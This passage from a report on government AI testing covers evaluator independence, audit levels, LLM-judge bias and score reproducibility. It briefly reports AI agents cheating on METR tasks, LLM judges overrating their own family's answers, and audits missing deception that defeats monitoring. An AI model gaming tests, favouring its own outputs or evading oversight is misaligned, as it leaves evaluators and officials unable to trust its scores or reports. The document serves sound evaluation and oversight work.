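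The arrangement also gives the evaluator a motive for leniency. If the centre could lose early access to the next model over a harsh report, its staff may soften their wording without anyone asking them to. Developers have reasons to stay on good terms with the centre, since many want government contracts and would prefer to avoid compulsory testing. This gives the centre informal leverage, which is probably weakest when a company expects a bad result.

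Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, borrow a rule from financial auditing that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. CAISSI could apply this idea without new powers by stating in each report what it asked for, what it received and how long it had. Developers could still refuse requests, but readers would be able to see what they had withheld.

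### Contractors with customers to please

A government that lacks specialists can hire a company to build its tests, but companies with the right skills often also work for AI developers. One example is Scale AI, which built the chemistry benchmark DualChem with CAISSI. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), CAISSI and other government experts informed the benchmark's scope and question categories.

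Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) says the company has worked with the world's leading model builders since 2023. Much of that work has been supplying them with training data. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Scale therefore has customers and a large shareholder among the developers whose models such a benchmark would compare. The government did not pay Scale for DualChem under their cooperative research agreement, because a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment under such an agreement but cannot give its partner money.

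None of this shows that Scale favoured anyone, and DualChem's main results were unflattering to the whole industry. The conflict of interest would matter more if an agency used the scores to choose between companies. A firm that sells training data knows what sort of questions its customers' models were trained on, and could unintentionally write a test that favours those models, even if it keeps the test questions private.

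An agency could reduce the risk by asking the contractor how much it earns from each developer it tests. It could also write 100 of the 600 questions itself and have another laboratory run them. If one developer's models did much better on the contractor's questions than on the agency's, someone should find out why. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors keep assurance work strictly separate from consulting and avoid depending on any one client. Other industries often limit the share of a firm's yearly fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%, but the group concedes that the limit may have to be higher in AI because there are so few leading developers to audit.

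Scale complains that developers currently control what gets tested, how it is tested, and what the public learns. The company wants outside evaluators to be "the backbone" of a better system. Its complaint is largely justified, though Scale sells the service it recommends.

### The FrontierMath dispute

A test can also lose credibility because of who paid for it. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with around 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

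In January 2025, critics complained that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set to which OpenAI would not have the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of the o3 announcement, and admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to disclose it.

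In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10%. The lower score does not prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the announced one, OpenAI had probably given the announced model more computing power, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. But OpenAI had the solutions and had made only a verbal promise about their use, so outsiders had no good way to rule out such training.

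OpenAI's money paid for expert problems that a small non-profit might not have been able to afford. Epoch could have kept that benefit and avoided most of the damage by naming the funder from the start and withholding the solutions from OpenAI. A government agency that adopts an existing benchmark should ask who paid for it and who has seen the answers, because the benchmark's public description may omit both.

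### Closeness to the White House

Governments also have a stake in some results. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 12, 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

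In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House connection was informal. The centre still belonged to the Commerce Department, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

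The centre had lost two directors since April. The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing the Washington Post, MeriTalk reported that Burns was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by early November.

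Critics of the White House connection told the Associated Press that politics could influence decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. The administration has promised to keep the United States ahead in AI, so a report that a leading American model is dangerous would be awkward for it, while the same finding about a Chinese model would support its case for a tougher line on China. CAISSI tests both countries' models, and an official could serve these preferences without falsifying a score, by delaying one report and hurrying another.

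Supporters answer that closeness to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which is a serious argument for such a small organisation. A warning about a model is useful only if it reaches someone who can act before the model's release, and a centre deep within the Commerce Department may struggle to get that person's attention. Giving the White House early access to results, but no power over their wording or timing, would keep most of the benefit. The danger comes from the power to edit or delay results, and an informal arrangement leaves it unclear who has that power.

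### Legal protection and its limits

The Pentagon's operational test office has legal protections that CAISI lacks. The President appoints its director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports directly to the defence secretary, without prior review or approval by any other official. The director also reports to Congress every year. A major weapons programme cannot enter full production until the director has reported on its operational tests. The law largely bars the manufacturer's staff from those tests, except in roles they would also fill when the weapon is in use.

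These rules address the risk of delay or editing, because Congress receives findings even if the defence secretary dislikes them. But they do not guarantee the office enough staff to produce findings. Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut the staff from about 94 to 46, on the grounds that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of equipment. With half as many people, the office must examine fewer systems or examine them less closely, even if nobody interferes with its reports. Much military AI is also not part of a major weapons programme, so the strongest protections may not cover it.

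Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST, MeriTalk reported. Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish, but to protect its findings Congress would also have to specify who appoints the director and who receives the reports, and perhaps set a minimum budget.

### Existing models of independent testing

Other industries have long relied on accredited laboratories. ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires competent staff, validated methods, estimates of measurement uncertainty and continuing checks for threats to impartiality. An accreditation body assesses whether a laboratory meets these requirements. The standard doesn't prohibit a product's maker from paying for its test, and the US government accepts this arrangement when it buys encryption products. The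 vendor pays an accredited laboratory, and NIST and its Canadian partner review the laboratory's report before they issue a certificate. The laboratory is at grade 2 on the control scale, but the government's review makes it riskier for the laboratory to favour its client.

Accreditation works best when everyone agrees on how to do the test. An encryption laboratory can check a product against a detailed standard that changes slowly, but an AI laboratory might follow its documented method perfectly and still use a benchmark that no longer distinguishes between models. Accreditation would help with careless testing and undisclosed conflicts, but it could not make up for the lack of settled methods. Standards for impartiality also have gaps. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that ISO/IEC 42006, which governs the bodies that certify how organisations manage AI, has no requirements on shared technology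 or on who could have altered the evidence.

Independent verification and validation, in which a separate team checks software throughout its development, is common in spaceflight and defence. The main engineering standard for the practice, IEEE 1012, describes three kinds of independence. The team's members did not build the system, they decide for themselves what to examine, and their budget comes from outside the project. For the shipping software, such a team could inspect the search function months before the final test and find that it ignores reports with misspelled names. This practice suits systems that an agency commissions, but it is harder to apply to a commercial model because the developer has usually finished most of the work before the government sees it.

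Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for private audits of leading AI companies. At higher levels, auditors get more access and must meet stricter independence rules.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | Independence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: limited** | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The model through an online interface, with some internal information | Standard disclosure of conflicts | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that need skilled elicitation |
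| **2: moderate** | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Accreditation, cooling-off periods, income from several clients | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas that the auditors did not sample |
| **3: high** | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, and authority to examine any decision | Payment from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
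| **4: very high** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks and short-notice inspections as well | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The group is very uncertain about the costs. In January 2026 it considered only level 1 achievable immediately, and expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-year. It recommends level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models and would gain from more auditing, so their case for demand deserves some caution. Their account of what a short audit can miss is more persuasive, because it counts against a service such organisations already sell.

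Government testing does not fit neatly into these levels. CAISSI's state funding resembles level 3, but its access depends on the developers' consent. A developer's internal testers, by contrast, know the model deeply but have little independence. A single level can hide such differences, so an agency relying on an audit should ask separately how much the auditors saw and who paid them.

### The price of independence

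People often argue that outsiders know too little about a model, and have too little access to it, to test it well. The argument about knowledge has some force. Few people can evaluate the most capable models, and many of them own shares in the companies that build them. If governments excluded everyone who had worked at an AI company, they would lose some of the best candidates. Burns would have brought experience from two leading developers, but that experience was reportedly why he was removed.

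Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor should hold no shares in the audited company and other team members should disclose any they hold. Someone who recently left the company could do a narrow technical job for the audit but not lead it. This would keep some scarce expertise available, but a lead auditor who understands much less than the specialist may end up accepting the specialist's judgement on everything important.

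Money is probably a bigger obstacle than conflicts of interest. At the group's estimated prices, CAISSI's entire $10 million would pay for 17 to 33 limited audits a year, or at most ten moderate ones, with nothing left for research or guidance on methods. The centre can borrow experts from other agencies, but those agencies need them for their own work.

In national security, outsiders also know things that developers don't. Scientists at a weapons laboratory can judge which step in making a chemical agent usually defeats an amateur, and NSA staff know how real networks resist attack. An AI company can hire such people, but it cannot easily obtain the classified information they use. An independent evaluator therefore knows less about the model than its developer does, but can know more about the threat.

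The evaluator can make up for part of what it lacks by accepting the developer's help while keeping control. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks with the evaluator's tools and 45% with a set-up that the developer supplies. The evaluator can rerun the developer's set-up itself and publish both figures. For a danger test, the 45% deserves more weight, because a skilled attacker might find an equally good set-up. But the developer has less reason to help raise a danger score than a fitness score, so the evaluator still needs enough skill to notice a half-hearted effort.

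How much access an independent evaluator gives up depends on the purpose of the test. In fitness testing, the vendor wants a sale, so the agency can make access a condition of the contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend doing this in public procurement, with especially strong requirements for defence. Evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. Access is a problem mainly in danger tests of closed models, where the developer may gain little from a full examination.

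Technical tools may ease fears that testing will expose confidential material. OpenMined, a non-profit, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try out secure hardware that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its own material private. So far the trials have covered only small systems that are not in commercial use. If the method works for large models, developers will find it harder to claim that outside tests would expose their trade secrets.

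A law could require companies to give evaluators access, and evaluators could then report honestly without risking their access to the next model. But a company forced to cooperate may supply only what the law lists. Engineers who cooperate willingly might mention that a certain setting greatly improves the model's performance, which no legal demand would have covered. For tests of the most serious dangers, guaranteed access is probably worth losing that help, since an evaluator can work around an unhelpful engineer more easily than a missing model.

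## Who grades the answers, and can the grader be trusted?

An independent evaluator can still publish a wrong score if the grader makes mistakes. The grader can be a human expert, an LLM judge or a program that applies a fixed rule.

| Grader | Cost | Consistency | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program** | Skilled work to write, then almost nothing per answer | Same output, same verdict | Fails right answers in an unexpected form, or passes poor work that satisfies the rule |
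| **Human expert** | High for every answer, and higher if the work needs a clearance | Varies between experts, and with fatigue | Inconsistent verdicts on borderline answers |
| **LLM judge** | Low per answer, plus the cost of checking it against experts | Fairly steady until the provider updates the model | Overrates text like its own, and repeats other models' mistakes |

The time grading takes often determines who does it. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has 48,562 marking criteria. A doctor who spent one minute on each would need about 800 hours to grade a single model.

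### Rules that are too strict or too loose

A grading program works well for questions with a definite answer, but whoever writes it has to foresee every form a right answer might take. CORE-Bench, a Princeton University benchmark, tests whether an AI agent can use a scientific paper's code and data to reproduce its results. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% under the automatic grader and 95% after the team corrected nine faulty tasks.

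The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range where another run's result should fall. On some tasks all three runs gave the same number, so the interval had no width and the program rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the program rejected answers based on reasonable readings of them. The team regraded eight tasks as correct and dropped one because a dataset it needed was no longer online.

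These faults were hard to notice when the best agents scored around 20%, because few agents got far enough to expose them. An agency should therefore recheck its grading programs whenever a much stronger model arrives.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the CORE-Bench error as a 17% underestimate, although 17 percentage points would be more exact. It also cites a post by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, about a scoring bug in METR's HCAST software tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR later announced a revised set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It had removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and redefined 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, agents could easily cheat, or the scoring function had errors.

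Kirgis and colleagues found even more faults in τ-Bench Airline, a simulation of customer service. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. After checking by hand, they concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. Without those tasks, the share of tasks a model passed in all five attempts, averaged across 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Removing tasks that almost every agent fails will always raise the average, so the result depends on how sound the manual check was.

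Grading programs also pass poor work. Kirgis and colleagues cite research finding that software maintainers would have rejected half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do much worse when graders assess their work as a whole. Scores can also depend heavily on how graders treat cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the longest tasks the model could complete half the time at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

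A test for dangerous abilities needs especially close checks on failed answers, because an overly strict grading rule can hide an ability. If the test is meant to show that a system is fit for use, the passed answers need the closest checks.

### Experts who disagree

Human experts handle unexpected answers better, but they disagree about borderline ones. In the shipping example, one analyst could defend giving credit for report 22 because it shows the ship slowing down near the port, while another could defend giving none on the grounds that this proves nothing.

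People disagree even about short, simple texts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used public data in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At least 80% of them agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items Kohli drew. The sample included many contentious items by design, and the annotators were not specialists, so experts with a good rubric may well agree more often. An agency can check whether its experts do by having two of them grade the same answers separately before it treats either one's grades as the truth.

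### Judges that favour their own text

Many LLM judges overrate text from their own model family, a group of related models from one developer. This self-preference is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may rate its own text higher simply for being better.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using two benchmarks where a program can check every criterion. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with 5,685 usable tests. Twelve models did the tasks, then graded their own and one another's answers. The researchers measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met. They divided a judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated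 models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 overlooked failures about 20 times as often in its own code as in unrelated models' code. The ratio was about 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight of the twelve judges showed a clear bias. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on this benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts right, and it seldom overlooked a failure. A judge can therefore be very accurate overall and still be unfair to particular competitors.

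A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared answers that the judges had found about equally hard to grade. GPT-5's ratio fell, but stayed between about 7 and 15 in the three groups with usable data. GPT-oss-120B's ratio dropped to 1.1 among the hardest answers, so difficulty may explain much of that model's apparent bias. The evidence from IFEval is weaker, since only two of the twelve ratios were clearly above 1, although eleven were above it.

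HealthBench's criteria are more subjective and no program checks them, so the researchers compared each judge with the majority verdict of five large models. After adjusting for how strict each judge was overall, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The Llama models showed no strong self-preference. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more bias than those about accuracy. Comparing two answers produced much more bias than checking one answer against a rubric. An agency can reduce the bias by asking the judge narrow, checkable questions about one answer at a time.

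*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the use of one model as a judge, with its answers serving as the answer key for other models. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had chosen the same one. Some judges also substantially overstated the accuracy of models from their own provider. In the shipping example, a judge without an answer key might misread report 22 the same way the system did and mark its answer correct. A key written by an analyst would remove much of that risk.

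### Why nine judges may count as two

Evaluators sometimes have several models grade each answer and take the majority verdict. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel contains the equivalent of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. The correlation is 0 if one judge's error says nothing about whether another will err, and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten members of one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers would. Nine judges with r = 0.44 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would count as fewer than 2.3.

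Kohli tested nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. The task in MNLI and SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in AlphaNLI it is to choose the more plausible of two explanations. For these three, Kohli treated the majority answer of the 100 human annotators as correct. The task in RewardBench, which comes with its own answer key, is to choose the better of two responses. Kohli measured how much each pair of judges' errors overlapped, and simulated how a majority vote would have performed if judges with the same individual weaknesses had erred independently.

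| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average correlation of errors** | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| **Effective number of judges** | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| **Accuracy of the majority vote** | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| **Accuracy of the best single judge** | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| **Predicted majority accuracy with independent errors** | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

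The best single judge roughly matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets, but an evaluator needs some correct answers to identify that judge. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. On MNLI, Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, and a panel with one judge from each family had an effective size of only 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways to combine the votes, but the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

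Even unanimous verdicts were less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

Some items are hard for everyone, which could make the models' errors coincide even if the models had no deeper similarity. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items that divided the human annotators to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so human disagreement accounts for little of it. An item can still be easy for people and hard for every current model, and a panel's agreement on such an item is falsely reassuring. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes on the same data.

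All four datasets use questions answered by choosing from a short list, and judges may err more independently when they grade long reports. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern of shared errors between LLM judges and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study could not separate several possible causes, including similar training and grading conventions that the rubric left unstated. A better rubric could state those conventions, but it would not change how the judges were trained.

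Correlation also weakens a check by a single grader. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for the chance that a system and its checker both miss a fault. If each misses a fraction p of faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

Suppose a system and its checker each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 1% of faults, so 10 in every 1,000 go undetected. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, and 55 in every 1,000 go undetected.

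Having different people write the software does not guarantee independence either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance. For the most important checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend a program with fixed rules rather than more models. In the shipping example, a program could check the report numbers, and an LLM judge would grade only the explanation.

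### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

If an evaluator knows how often a judge errs, it can correct the overall score. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 85% of wrong ones, and passes 62% of a system's answers. The 62% consists of 95% of the right answers plus 15% of the wrong ones. The true share of right answers is therefore

(0.62 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.47 / 0.80,

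or about 59%. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

An error of three percentage points may not change a purchasing decision, but the error can be much larger in a test of dangerous capabilities, where most attempts fail. If a model succeeds at 2% of dangerous tasks, the same judge would pass about 17% of its attempts, because it wrongly accepts 15% of the failures. Officials who saw only the raw score would think the model's success rate was about eight times what it is.

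The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every system. Suppose the judge rejects 85% of wrong answers from most models but only 70% of those from its own family. A system from that family with a true score of 59% would get a raw score of 68%, and the standard correction would lower it only to 66%. For this reason, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* advises evaluators to measure a judge's errors separately for each model it grades.

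To measure those errors, experts grade a random sample of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. A sample of 200 from the system in the example would contain only about 82 wrong answers, so the rejection rate of 85% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 93%. Over that range, the corrected score runs from about 54% to 62%.

Simple agreement with the experts can be a misleading statistic. If the experts pass 90% of answers, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing actual agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

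(actual − chance) / (1 − chance).

The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The judge in the earlier example agrees with the experts on 91% of answers, against 52% by chance, so its kappa is about 0.81. For larger groups of graders, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha. Kohli reports values of 0.55 to 0.58, considered only moderate agreement, among the nine judges on the three sentence-reasoning datasets. Neither statistic shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, so an evaluation report should also give both error rates.

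Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of machine grades with a small number of human ones. Suppose a machine judge grades 2,000 answers and passes 62%. Experts and the judge then both grade another 200, drawn at random from the same system's answers. On these, the judge wrongly passes 12 and wrongly fails 6, so its pass rate is 3 percentage points too high. The evaluator subtracts this from 62% to get 59%. The margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 6.8 from the 200 human grades alone. Without the judge, experts would have had to grade about 430 answers to get the same margin of error.

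Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that limits this saving. If the judge is no more capable than the model under test, no correction of this kind can cut the required human grading by more than half. The judge in the example cuts it by slightly more than half because it is right 91% of the time and the system only 59%. An agency testing the most capable model available may have no better judge to use, so it should budget for a good deal of expert time. If the experts are wrong, all these corrections will carry their mistakes into the score.

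### Rules for a government grader

Five working rules follow from this evidence. Some are supported by the guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for outside evaluators, and others are inferences from the research.

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| **Use a judge from a different model family than the system under test** | Inferred from the studies of self-preference |
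| **Freeze the judge's version and the rubric before the final run** | The Network asks for the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model; freezing the version is an inference from that |
| **Hide the vendor's name from the grader** | Inferred from research on labels |
| **Have people review disputed cases** | The Network recommends periodic human review, and validation on a representative sample; the focus on disputed cases is an inference |
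| **Give vendors no access to the verdicts** | Inferred from the vendor's interest in the score |

The rule about model families is hard to follow when an agency compares products from all the leading developers, because any strong judge is likely to come from the same family as one of the products. The agency could use a different judge for each product, but that would conflict with the Network's advice to grade them all the same way. The agency would do better to use one judge for all products, measure its errors on each product separately, and send more of the answers from models in the judge's own family to human graders. Using a judge from a different developer doesn't guarantee independence either. Pombal and colleagues cite research in which judges favoured models trained on data that the judges had generated.

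An open-weight judge is the easiest to freeze. The Network accepts that evaluators may need to refine a rubric after seeing early outputs, and asks them to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The agency should therefore finish refining its rubric on practice answers. When it replaces the judge, it can have the old and new judges grade the same stored answers to see how far the scores shift.

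Names can influence a judge even if the text stays the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another's biases verdicts in both directions. Removing the names takes almost no effort, but it cannot completely hide an answer's origin, because some models can recognise their own writing. The agency should hide names from human graders too, since an analyst may have a favourite supplier.

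Kohli's figures give a rough idea of what reviewing disputed cases would achieve. The nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and those items contained about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. Reviewing them all would catch around 90% of the errors, but people would have to grade two thirds of the test. The other 10% were in unanimous verdicts, so reviewers should also check a random sample of those. At METR, software and staff both flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people check them before deciding whether to change the score. A full evaluation there typically takes at least one to two weeks.

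A vendor that sees the verdict on every answer can learn what the judge rewards and adjust its product to match. But keeping every verdict secret would stop outsiders from finding real mistakes. The CORE-Bench team learned of several grading errors from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who had tried a different scaffold. Vendors, though, will mostly report errors that lowered their own scores. An agency could show vendors the verdicts only on items it is about to retire, and let them appeal to a reviewer who does not work for the project office. For each appeal, the reviewer should also recheck some answers that the vendor passed, and the same items in its competitors' results.

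## When is a result reproducible?

Even a grader that makes no mistakes will produce unstable scores if the system's answers keep changing. Suppose the agency that wants to buy shipping software runs the same test on it twice and gets 80% on Monday and 78% on Tuesday. A contractor who follows the agency's written method on other computers gets 71%. The agency's two scores show how repeatable the result is, meaning whether the same team gets it again with the same set-up. The contractor's score shows how reproducible it is, meaning whether a different team can get it with a different set-up. Reproducibility is harder to achieve because the contractor knows only what the agency wrote down.

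The scores need only match within a stated margin, so evaluators have to know how much variation to expect before they can tell whether a score of 71% contradicts one of 80% or is lower by chance.

### Why scores vary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token. A setting called temperature controls how the next token is chosen. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, and at zero the system always picks the most probable one. A model at temperature zero should therefore give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but in practice it often does not.

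Rounding can cause a model to give different answers to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. In a typical program, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A company's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of addition. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the same batch may well produce the same output every time, but a user cannot control which batch a request joins. When two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer follows from the new choice. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) points out that LLM judges have the same problem.

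*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of processor and found significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is less certain, but negligible variation near 0 or 1. The amount of variation also depends on the number format. In tests of four open-weight models, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of the top token varied roughly five to eleven times as much in BF16 as in FP16, which also uses 16 bits but keeps more significant digits.

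Many changed tokens are harmless, such as "that" in place of "the". Token changes matter more for agents, because one different word in a search query can lead to different documents and a different next step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the bug-fixing benchmark. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, so a two- or three-point improvement in a single run may be noise. Scores on individual tasks can vary far more. On an expense claim in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

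The harness and its prompts can affect a score more than chance does. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another. Both figures circulated as the model's MMLU score.

The scaffold has a similar effect on agents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks and rated the reliability of their rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means chance and test conditions play no part in the order. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, rated between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models rated only 0.148 to 0.841, because some models suit some scaffolds better than others.

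Adding tasks does little to solve this. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark approaches

M / (M + I/s),

where M is the variance that comes from real differences between models, I is the variance that comes from some models suiting some scaffolds, and s is the number of scaffolds. If M and I are equal, two scaffolds limit the reliability to 0.67 and four limit it to 0.80. Hardy and colleagues estimated that unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability in their data by at most 0.097. Nine of their benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates of scaffold effects are rough.

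An agency that buys a finished product can test that product alone and largely ignore other scaffolds. Evaluators testing whether a model is dangerous should try several scaffolds, because an attacker may build a different one.

Many models also let the user choose how long the model reasons before answering. More reasoning generally improves performance and costs more, so a score means little without the effort setting and token limit. It makes sense to run a fitness test with the budget the agency will pay for in daily use, and a danger test with the budget a determined attacker could afford.

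Refusals also change the score. A model that could solve 80% of the tasks but refuses 10% of them at random scores 72%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off, justify the choice, and describe any attempt to bypass them.

The table lists what evaluators need to hold constant or record. The last column applies to models that a company hosts and evaluators reach over the internet.

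| Source of variation | What to fix or record | Can an outside evaluator control it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Sampling and rounding** | Temperature, related sampling settings, random seed, number of runs | Partly; some reasoning models do not let users set the temperature |
| **Prompt and scaffold** | Full prompt text, tools, step limits, and the commit hash, a code that identifies the exact version of the software | Yes |
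| **Reasoning effort and token budget** | Effort setting, token limit, number of attempts | Usually |
| **Serving configuration** | Provider, number format, context length, and processor type if known | No, except by choosing a provider |
| **Model updates** | Exact dated version, and the dates of the test | Only if the provider offers fixed versions |
| **Safeguards** | On, off or reduced, and any methods used to bypass them | Only with the developer's agreement |

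Published results seldom include details of how the model was run. Batzner and colleagues collected results for 22,235 models in 31 formats. On average across the formats, 27% of results named the platform that ran the model and 23% gave the temperature. When all results were pooled, the platform was missing or unknown for 98% of them.

### Hosted models and local copies

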